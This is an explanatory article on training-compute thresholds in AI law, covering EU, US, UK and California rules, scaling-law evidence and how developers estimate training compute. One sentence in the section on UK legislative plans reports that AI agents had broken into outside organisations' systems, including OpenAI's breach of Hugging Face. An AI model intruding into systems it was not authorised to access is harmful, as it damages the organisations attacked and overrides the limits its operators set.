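# Training-Compute Thresholds in AI Law, and How Monitoring Compute Compares with Governing Data or Talent

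## What is a training-compute threshold?

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law, that separates the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models from the rest. If training a model takes more than this amount, a legal duty or presumption applies to the model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which is no longer in force, set it at 10²⁶. In a March 2023 white paper, the UK government raised the possibility of a looser rule that would require reporting for models over a certain size.

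Lawmakers who set a training-compute threshold are concerned with a model's capabilities and the harm that could follow from them. Nobody can measure those before the model exists, and measuring them afterwards is difficult, so lawmakers use training compute, which can be measured, as a proxy.

### The inputs to a model

Three technical inputs go into an AI model: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) adds a fourth input, the people who supply the know-how. Data is the raw material, such as text or images. Algorithms are the code that sets the model's design and training method. Compute is the hardware capacity that runs the algorithms. People produce all three and run the training. Their know-how can also achieve a great deal without more data or compute. The researchers who invented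 the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had about as much of both as their predecessors.

A model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this process takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step on a decimal number. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) prefer the broader word "operations" because developers may come to rely on whole-number arithmetic instead.

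FLOP, the total number of operations performed, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number that hardware performs each second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, about 5,300 chips would take ten weeks to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In practice they would take longer, since chips rarely sustain their rated speed. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models and, as Sastry and colleagues describe, a reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster running at exactly 10²⁰ operations per second would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

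Training begins with pre-training, a broad run over a large dataset. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, for instance by further training on selected examples or on human ratings of its answers. A threshold that counts only pre-training compute leaves post-training out. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that such fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. But they also cited estimates that post-training techniques could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The second International AI Safety Report, which a law blogger quotes in *AI Safety* (2026), credits a growing part of recent progress to techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

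Once a model is in use, producing each answer takes more computation, known as inference. A single answer takes very little compute next to a training run, but there are so many answers that inference uses most of the world's AI compute, according to Sastry and colleagues. Inference for users does not count toward a training threshold.

### Three meanings of "size"

When people call a model large, they usually mean that it has many parameters, but they could also mean that it learned from a lot of data or that its training took a lot of compute. Lawmakers have mostly settled on compute. The three measures often rise together, but they can also diverge widely, as they do among the language models listed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The compute column below is estimated from the parameter and token counts, at roughly six operations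 per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |

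Of the models in the table, Chinchilla has the fewest parameters, the most training data and the second-most compute. It outperformed Gopher, GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG across a wide range of tests. A legal threshold of 100 billion parameters would have covered every model in the table except Chinchilla, while a threshold of 4 × 10²³ operations would have included it.

These historical models all used less than a tenth of the EU's figure. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary of that report.

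### Why researchers expected compute to track capability

Part of the reason was experience from earlier AI research. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that simple methods with more computing power kept overtaking systems that researchers had built around hand-coded human knowledge. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. This was much faster than chips were getting cheaper, and companies paid for the larger runs because they kept producing better models.

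The quantitative case came from studies of "scaling laws", formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The training text, between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They also varied the models' shape and the length of training, and measured each model's loss on text held back from training.

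Loss here is average prediction error. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower probability means a higher loss. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero, but no model can reach that because language is not fully predictable.

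Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law, as any of parameters, data or compute increased, provided the other two were not holding it back. For compute that was well spent, the relation was

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C the training compute and C₀ a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. The small exponent means that progress is steady but expensive: ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Doubling the number of parameters lowers it by about 5%. The proportions of the network mattered little by comparison. Within wide limits, a deep, narrow model and a shallow, broad one of the same size reached almost the same loss. That was a striking result, since it suggested that one could forecast a model's loss from a few gross quantities without knowing much about its design.

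They also asked how a developer should divide a fixed budget, and concluded that most of any increase in the budget should go toward more parameters. Their exponents alone seem to imply the opposite, because loss falls a little faster with data than with parameters. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains their conclusion by noting that larger models learn more from each token and so need fewer tokens.

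Hoffmann and colleagues revisited that question by training over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best way to divide compute between parameters and data using three methods: following models of fixed size through training runs of different lengths, comparing models of different sizes at the same compute, and fitting a formula to all the final losses. All three methods gave nearly the same result, that parameters and data should increase in about equal proportion. For ten times the compute, they recommended a little over three times as many parameters and tokens, whereas the earlier advice had been 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens.

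They traced the disagreement partly to how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers lower this rate as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, so measurements taken partway through a run made short training look worse than it was. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small.

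Chinchilla was trained to test the new advice. It used the same compute budget as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, disputes the confidence intervals around the scaling estimates.

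Both teams agreed that more compute, sensibly spent, predictably lowers the loss, and that matters more to a lawmaker than their disagreement over how to divide a compute budget. The disagreement does weaken the case for counting parameters. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer with many users has a reason to build a small model and train it for longer. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the ideal size and need only 20% more training compute. A company could therefore get under a parameter limit with little extra compute. But compute is an imperfect measure of a model's capability too, since Chinchilla was clearly better than Gopher with the same amount of training compute.

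There is also no settled theory of why the scaling results hold. Kaplan and colleagues said so in 2020, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the cause of the power law as an open question. The curves therefore describe regularities in past data, and extending them to larger models is extrapolation.

The other reservation is more serious for law. The curves predict average error in guessing the next token, which is not what worries legislatures. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a model's abilities might change abruptly even while this error falls smoothly, and later work supports this warning. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on particular tasks and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance improves steadily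 with scale on some tasks but levels off or gets worse on others.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that pre-training loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stays the same. A regulator comparing rival companies cannot assume this correspondence, because each company uses its own data.

### What the line does in law

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. Under such a rule, anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity, such as training compute, comes under closer regulatory scrutiny.

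A training-compute threshold is a bright-line rule, which lawyers contrast with a standard. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, because someone has to judge case by case whether a driver met it. A standard lets that person consider everything relevant, but it takes more work to apply and its results are harder to predict.

A developer can estimate training compute while still drawing up the budget, but can measure the model's test performance only after training and its number of users only after release. This timing matters because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, it is hard to require particular practices for handling training data of a company that learns after deployment that the law covers it. A rule also works better if outsiders can check the number it relies on. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning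 that companies may widely fail to comply when they alone decide whether they are covered.

The AI Act combines the two approaches. Its default threshold is 10²⁵ operations, but an annex lists other criteria that the regulator may weigh, including the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, test results and the number of business users.

The same number can also have different legal effects, depending on whether a law uses it in a definition or in a rebuttable presumption. If a statute defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, a model above that line is covered even if its developer can show that it is harmless. Under a rebuttable presumption, the authority treats a model above the line as covered unless the developer can show otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the party that knows the model best. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose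 model above 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", broadly a risk of large-scale harm. A model below the line is not necessarily safe, and the Act provides for a scientific panel that can alert the regulator to risky models that the numerical thresholds miss.

Any threshold of this kind will misclassify some cases. The EU's Digital Services Act, one of the comparisons in the California report, places heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A recipe site with 46 million users and hardly any harmful content would take on those duties, so the threshold is over-inclusive. A platform with 44 million users and a serious fraud problem would avoid them, so the threshold is also under-inclusive. Raising it to 60 million would exempt the recipe site, but also any dangerous platform with 45 to 60 million users. Lowering it would cover more dangerous platforms,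 but also more harmless ones. No number eliminates both errors, because a threshold sorts platforms into two groups while their risk varies by degree.

Compute thresholds have the same problem. Heim and Koessler expect a low threshold to cover models that pose little danger and a high one to miss some dangerous models. The severity of these errors depends on what is measured as well as where the threshold is set. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic measures of company size, such as head count, because they can produce both kinds of error. Leading AI developers may have too few employees to be covered, while a very large, old firm in another industry would be covered for merely trying out AI.

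A legislature can accept more over-inclusion when the law demands less. An unnecessary notification means some paperwork for a company, whereas an unnecessary restriction on releasing a model could mean losing the product. Heim and Koessler would therefore attach only light or provisional duties to a proxy as crude as compute, and use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Bommasani and colleagues are warier of compute thresholds, but favour the same role for them if lawmakers use them at all.

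## Why did the UK white paper suggest monitoring training compute?

The British government raised the idea of a compute threshold in March 2023 as an example of how officials might monitor large language models at a time when ministers did not want to regulate them. The suggestion takes up three sentences of a long policy paper. The only duty it mentions is a duty to report, which is about the lightest that a law can attach to such a threshold.

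The UK government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles for AI, including safety, transparency and fairness. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields, at first without any legal duty to do so. The Conservative government wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A chatbot poses very different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice, and ministers thought that regulators who knew each field could best judge those risks.

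### The gap between regulators

Large language models did not fit this plan well. One model can end up in search engines, medical devices and financial and legal services, and a defect in it can quickly spread to every product other companies have built on it. Each of those products may come under a different regulator, or under none. Legal services regulators oversee only six kinds of activity, for example, so an AI system that drafted wills could operate outside their supervision. In case study 3.9, on accountability for large language models, the government conceded that no single regulator was likely to have them directly within its remit.

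*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government's response to the consultation on its white paper, illustrates the difficulty with an invented case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British company, which built it on a foreign developer's foundation model (a general model that other companies adapt). The foundation model was trained on biased employment records. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, who claims discrimination. The accountancy firm can be held liable under equality law, but it is hard to hold the companies behind the tool and the model liable. The foreign developer was best placed to prevent the fault but may have no legal reason to do so.

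In 2023 the government decided to monitor foundation models rather than try to close this gap by placing duties on their developers. It feared that making developers answer for everything others did with their models would hamper innovation, and it called specific action on foundation models "premature". A central government team would assess AI risks across the economy. If a risk fell outside every regulator's remit, the team would suggest a remedy, such as changing one of those remits. Large language models would be one of the team's main concerns.

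The UK government suggested monitoring training compute because it considered compute "much easier to assess and govern than other inputs such as data, or talent". Officials could hardly measure the danger of foundation models directly, since, as the government acknowledged, researchers did not agree on how the models worked, what risks they posed or even what they could do. The white paper added that monitoring compute could involve statutory reporting requirements for models "over a certain size".

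The white paper gave no number or unit for "size", and although the context suggests compute, the word could also have meant parameters. It also didn't specify who would have to report, to whom, or whether reports were due before or after training. A statutory duty would have required legislation, and the responsible minister, Michelle Donelan, wrote in the paper's foreword that the government did not intend to introduce any at first.

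In the third sentence, the government warned that compute could become a poorer guide to who had access to powerful models if AI development became increasingly open-source. Training a large model takes a great deal of compute, but someone who downloads the finished model doesn't have to repeat the training. Reports on training runs would therefore identify the organisations that make powerful models but miss many of those that hold copies. The warning also shows that officials wanted to know who had powerful models, as well as how powerful the models were.

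### The evidence behind the suggestion

The argument came from outside government. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022) had recommended monitoring compute the year before the white paper, in evidence to the UK government's *Future of compute review*, an independent panel's inquiry into the computing capacity the country would need. Officials cited this evidence in footnote 138, which follows the caveat. Jess Whittlestone worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. Shahar Avin and Katherine Collins were researchers at Cambridge, and Jack Clark and Jared Mueller worked for the AI developer Anthropic.

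According to its abstract, *Future of compute review* first recommended giving university researchers more compute, partly so that academics could scrutinise commercial work. It then recommended that the government look at ways to monitor and govern the use of compute in AI development. According to the paper, the government lacked both information about possible harms and effective tools to prevent them. Compute could help with both, because officials could look for potentially dangerous projects among those that used a lot of it, and could influence such projects by controlling how developers used it.

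Whittlestone and colleagues called compute "more easily monitored and governed than other inputs such as data, algorithms, and talent". The white paper's wording is very close, but officials made several cuts, including the word "algorithms". That omission matters because a better algorithm can give a developer the same capability with less compute, and a report on compute alone would not reveal the improvement.

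Officials also left out the two reasons given in the 2022 evidence, which were that compute is relatively easy to quantify and that both its supply and its use are highly centralised. Without them, the white paper's comparison with data and talent is unsupported. The evidence had also outlined a tiered system of monitoring and governance indexed to compute, which the white paper reduced to a single cut-off. Officials kept the word "govern", but the only measure they mentioned was reporting, which provides information but does not by itself restrain a developer.

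Compute is easy to measure, but lawmakers also need a reason to think that models trained with more of it deserve more attention. Whittlestone and colleagues argued briefly that compute-intensive progress was especially likely to have high-stakes effects that are hard to anticipate. A second submission to the same inquiry, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in Oxford, made the case more fully.

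Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, started from the link between compute and performance. One of their examples was Google's language model PaLM, which was trained on thousands of chips for more than 64 days, at a cost equivalent to $9 million to $23 million of cloud computing. They argued that performance is a useful guide to a system's potential impact, good or bad, because a more capable system has more uses. They also considered measuring data, but there was no agreed metric of data quality that a government could use.

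On this basis, they proposed only that larger allocations should come with more review if the government set up a fund to provide researchers with compute. They also expected regulatory burdens to start to grow with the capabilities of AI systems "in coming decades", and thought that compute could become an important factor in setting those burdens. Executive Order 14110 in the United States tied regulatory burdens to compute only fourteen months later.

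The review panel published its report on 6 March 2023 and took up almost none of this. Whittlestone and Avin, now writing with Heim, Anderljung and Girish Sastry of OpenAI, called the report a "missed opportunity" in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. They welcomed the panel's plans for research computing, but complained that it had acknowledged the new risks of compute-intensive AI in one short paragraph and made no practical recommendation about them.

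One of their own recommendations was that AI companies should report training runs above a "certain (very high) threshold", and perhaps later apply for a licence. The government could begin with a voluntary pilot. Another was that companies selling very large amounts of compute for AI development should check who their customers are, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. Their third reason for preferring compute to other inputs was that the hardware is hard to duplicate, whereas a thief can easily copy a dataset or a piece of code.

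The white paper came out about three weeks after the panel's report. Its reporting proposal probably also came from the 2022 evidence, since Whittlestone and colleagues referred readers to that evidence for the details of their own proposal. But the white paper says "a certain size", which could have meant almost anything, and omits the words "very high". A very high threshold would have required only a few of the largest companies to report.

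Three of the people behind these submissions worked for companies that would have had to report, which suggests that leading developers found the idea tolerable. The joint response also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in favour of giving governments insight into the largest training runs. Big companies may be able to live with rules that would burden their smaller rivals, and participants in the government's industry roundtables worried that some measures could entrench the market leaders. This concern applies less to a very high reporting threshold, because small companies would fall below it.

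### What the consultation found

The UK government asked the public three questions about foundation models. The second, question F2, asked whether measuring compute "provides a potential tool that could be considered" as part of the models' governance. The government reported that half of those who answered thought compute was an inadequate proxy for governance requirements. Many argued that technical change would soon make any compute threshold out of date. Some recommended assessing models by their capabilities and applications instead.

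Nearly half of respondents "somewhat agreed" that measuring compute would be useful. They suggested that, together with other measures, it could help decide whether a model should have to follow certain requirements. A few pointed out that it would also partly reflect a model's environmental impact.

These two groups may overlap, since someone can consistently think compute is a poor proxy on its own but a helpful one in combination. The government reported the sceptical answers in the main text of its response and the more favourable ones only in an annex, so the main text gives a more negative impression than the answers warrant.

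The figures are also rough. The government reported only proportions for F2, not counts. It received 409 written submissions and kept 359 after removing duplicates and blanks. Analysts left 84 of these out of the proportions because they were emails that did not follow the consultation's questions. The F2 results are therefore based on at most 275 submissions, and perhaps far fewer, because not everyone answered every question. The government cautioned that the sample might not represent public opinion.

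The next question, F3, was about better approaches to governing foundation models. Respondents favoured audits and evaluations, which some wanted to make compulsory, and about a third supported technical standards, assurance and similar tools. Fewer than ten asked for statutory requirements specifically for foundation models.

CLTR, whose researcher had led the 2022 evidence, replied to the consultation with *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*. It now recommended a voluntary pilot in which leading AI companies would tell the government about both their compute usage and their evaluations of what their models could do.

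### Dynamic thresholds

In its response, published in February 2024, the UK government still preferred voluntary measures for the time being, but it now expected every country to eventually need binding rules for the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. This was because, as it had said a year earlier, many regulators struggled to enforce existing rules against these developers, and the businesses that used the models often could not identify the risks. By the time of the response, the government had hosted the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, and founded an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Seven leading companies had also published their safety policies at its request.

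Under such rules, compute might help determine which developers had to obey the law, whereas the white paper suggested that officials monitor it. Those developers' duties could cover transparency about training data, risk management, corporate governance and the prevention of misuse. An error in the threshold would therefore matter more.

The government accepted the criticism that compute was an imperfect proxy, and wrote that it would rather define the scope of any rules by models' capabilities. But it added that some controls might have to be in place before anyone knew those capabilities, and that "limited and careful use of proxies" might then be necessary.

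It therefore proposed "dynamic thresholds" that could respond quickly to advances in AI. The first thresholds could be based on officials' forecasts of a model's capabilities. Officials would make these forecasts from the amount of compute used in training and from capability benchmarking, which tests models in areas where high capability would imply high risk. Preliminary analysis suggested that these two proxies together could predict capabilities reasonably well, at least for now, though a range of thresholds might be needed.

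This was a fair answer to the main complaints, because a threshold that moves is less likely to go out of date, and test results would correct some of the errors of a rule based on compute alone. But the government listed how to combine the two proxies in a "compound threshold" among its open questions. If the law covered only models that exceeded both limits, it would miss a model with dangerous skills and a small training run. Covering any model that exceeded either limit would fix that, but the law would then also apply to a large and harmless model.

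Another open question was how to give companies certainty while keeping the rules adaptable. If the threshold can change quickly, a model may be below it when a company sets the budget and above it by the time training ends, or the reverse.

The government also set demanding conditions for legislating. It would have to conclude that existing safeguards were no longer adequate, that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks, and that it had found targeted measures that would work. It would also have to doubt that every relevant company would carry out its voluntary commitments effectively, and be confident that new duties would significantly reduce the risks without unduly dampening innovation and competition. No legislation on these models followed before the Conservatives lost the July 2024 general election.

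### Legislative plans since 2024

Labour's election manifesto had promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. Both targeted much the same developers as the Conservatives' response, but neither explained how to determine which models were the "most powerful".

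More than two years later there was still no bill. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no legislation on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. A single regulator would directly remedy the problem in case study 3.9, where responsibility for one model is spread across many bodies. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

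By then the government was planning to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the plans in a speech on 12 October. The changes would cover how serious AI incidents and near misses are identified and reported. The speech followed several cases in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems, including OpenAI's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face.

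From compute reports, the kind in the white paper, the authorities learn that a large model exists or is on its way, while from incident reports they learn that something has gone wrong, or nearly so. Incident reporting has the advantage of dealing with actual dangers, but it gives no warning of a new model that has not yet caused trouble. It also still requires definitions. Infosecurity Magazine noted that the success of a mandatory scheme would depend on which organisations it covered and what counted as "frontier". The Conservatives had wanted compute thresholds to help settle this.

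Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She said that even the incident reporting was only under consideration, and that it might apply to operators of essential services that were attacked rather than to AI companies.

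Later that month the government appeared to go further. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that it had tabled a new clause that would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The foreign reach matters because, as Narayan had acknowledged, other countries develop much of the technology Britain depends on. A duty to report training compute would miss most of the largest training runs if it applied only in the UK.

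Voluntary access had also proved fragile. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. Narayan confirmed in his speech that the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had resumed its tests of leading American models. In 2024 the Conservatives had named a lack of confidence in voluntary measures as one condition for legislating, but they were thinking of companies that might not cooperate rather than another government blocking access.

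The bill was changing quickly. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counted 64 government amendments and noted that the science and technology department, which had proposed the bill, no longer existed. That department had also produced the white paper. In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko wanted amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, and Lord Birt wanted a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government was rejecting.

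In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, set out ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. It said the UK lacked statutory powers to obtain access to models, independent checks on developers' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity. It also identified a need for stronger safeguards when a developer releases a model irreversibly, a concern similar to the white paper's caveat about open-source development. None of the ten headings mentions training compute.

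## How is a model's training compute counted?

If the UK white paper had specified a number for "a certain size", each developer would still have had to work out how much computation was used to train its model. Developers usually estimate this total rather than count every operation. They can base the estimate on the model's design and the amount of training data, or on the chips used and how long they ran.

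The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use either method. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. It is an outside study for the Commission's research centre and does not represent the Commission's position.

### Estimating from the design

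The architecture method uses the formula

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D the number of tokens it processes during training. Repeated text counts each time. One of the Commission's examples is a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes about 10 trillion training tokens.

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, making two operations. The backward pass takes about four. One multiplication and addition carries the prediction error back to earlier layers, and another works out how the parameter should change. If a developer freezes some parameters, the computer can skip this last pair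 of operations, and the figure for those parameters falls from six to four.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold.

The formula leaves out some of the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates the tokens in a passage to one another. The omitted computation grows with the length of the passage. For Llama, Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed calculation that includes it and comes to 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the simple formula is only about 6% too low. Most of the training passages were about 8,000 tokens long, and only about 5% of the training used passages of 131,000 tokens. The error would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

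A more serious mistake is to use the wrong number of parameters. Llama is a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so most of its parameters are not used for any given token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold and more than Llama's total.

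The size of DeepSeek's cluster supports the lower figure. It had 2,048 chips, an eighth as many as Meta used, and would have had to run several times as long as Meta's to do more arithmetic. The European Commission's version of the formula uses the total parameter count, but the Commission offers it only for some dense models. For other designs, a developer can multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which in effect counts only the active parameters.

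Sometimes the number of training tokens determines whether a model passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Mistral Large 4, a 2026 model with 49 billion active parameters, would pass it at about 34 trillion tokens. With as much data as DeepSeek-V3, it would reach less than half the threshold. Training on 34 trillion tokens is no longer implausible, since the Commission's examples include a model with 600 million parameters that was trained on 36 trillion.

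### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the rate on the chip's data sheet, in FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of that rate the chips achieve in practice, typically 20% to 60% for language models. Chips fall short of peak speed because they spend time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds up the results.

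Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. At the peak speed the Commission uses for this chip, 989 trillion FLOP/s, the cluster could perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each second. At 40% utilisation, it would have needed about 68 days to perform the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the architecture method gives, which is plausible because the largest training runs usually last two to four months. But someone who knew only the number of chips and the 68 days would have to guess the utilisation. A guess of 20% would give 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a guess of 60% would give 5.7 × 10²⁵.

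Chips work roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so using the peak speed for the wrong format can double or halve the estimate. Hardware failures affect the estimate much less. During Llama's training, a chip failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only about 1%.

Even with good records, the two methods rarely agree exactly. The chips do some work that the simple formula leaves out, such as part of the attention calculation. Developers also often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them when needed, which adds to the chips' work without improving the model.

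A hardware estimate includes recomputation if the developer measures utilisation by how busy the chips were. It excludes recomputation if the developer instead records how many tokens the cluster processed each second and converts them into FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. This second method already uses the architecture formula, so its result can be expected to agree with the architecture estimate.

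Erben and colleagues compared the hardware and architecture estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that developers report both and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together). For regulators who want only one estimate, Erben and colleagues preferred the hardware method, which is simple and reveals less about a model's design. But it gives only a single total for everything the chips did. A regulator who wanted to exclude a particular training technique from the count would need the architecture method, which can give a separate figure for each stage.

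By contrast, the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, describes the architecture method as more precise and often better. It suggests using the hardware method for a first look at which models might be near a threshold.

### Which computation counts

Both methods give a meaningful total only after someone decides which computation to count toward the model. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training. They argued that scaling laws describe the effect of pre-training compute, so there was little evidence of what a combined total would predict. They added that fine-tuning used little compute, and that measuring compute again each time a company adapted a model would be very burdensome.

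Their point that the compute involved is small has weakened. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, pre-training took 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on other methods that can use a lot of compute. Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote both papers, had by then joined them in recommending that developers count all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters. They admitted that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

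The AI Act takes the broader view. Recital 111, part of its explanatory preamble, includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's SB 53, a 2025 law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, includes compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. Its short definition leaves many details open.

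| Computation | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included if it updates parameters or otherwise adds to capabilities | No specific rule | Included |
| Generating synthetic data | Included unless the data is publicly accessible | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Abandoned runs | Excluded if they contribute only lessons for researchers | Excluded | No specific rule |
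| Merged models | Includes the compute behind all the combined parameters | Includes all of it if the parts then train together | No specific rule |
| Number precision | All operations count equally | All operations count equally | Covers integer and floating-point operations |
| Recomputation to save memory | Excluded | Excluded | No specific rule |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely in future. The European Commission does not name the technique, but developers must count any computation that directly updates the model's parameters. The computation used for the attempts probably counts too, because the Commission's general rule covers all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. Developers may leave out the training of a separate model that does the scoring.

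Including the attempts can greatly increase the total. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so counting only the updates would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves depended on the system's abilities at the time and would have been of little use for training a different model.

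Synthetic data, which an AI model generates for use in training, raises a similar problem. If the data is not public, the Commission requires developers to count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples they discarded. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on only the best ten, but must count the compute for generating all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the same model does both and the samples are equally long, generating the 100 samples takes over three times as much compute as training on the ten.

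The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. The exemption is practical, but two developers could train identical models on identical text and report different totals, depending on whether the text was public. Erben and colleagues would exclude all synthetic data that could be reused to train other models, because they did not want to penalise a company for making data that a rival could buy. They acknowledged, however, that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

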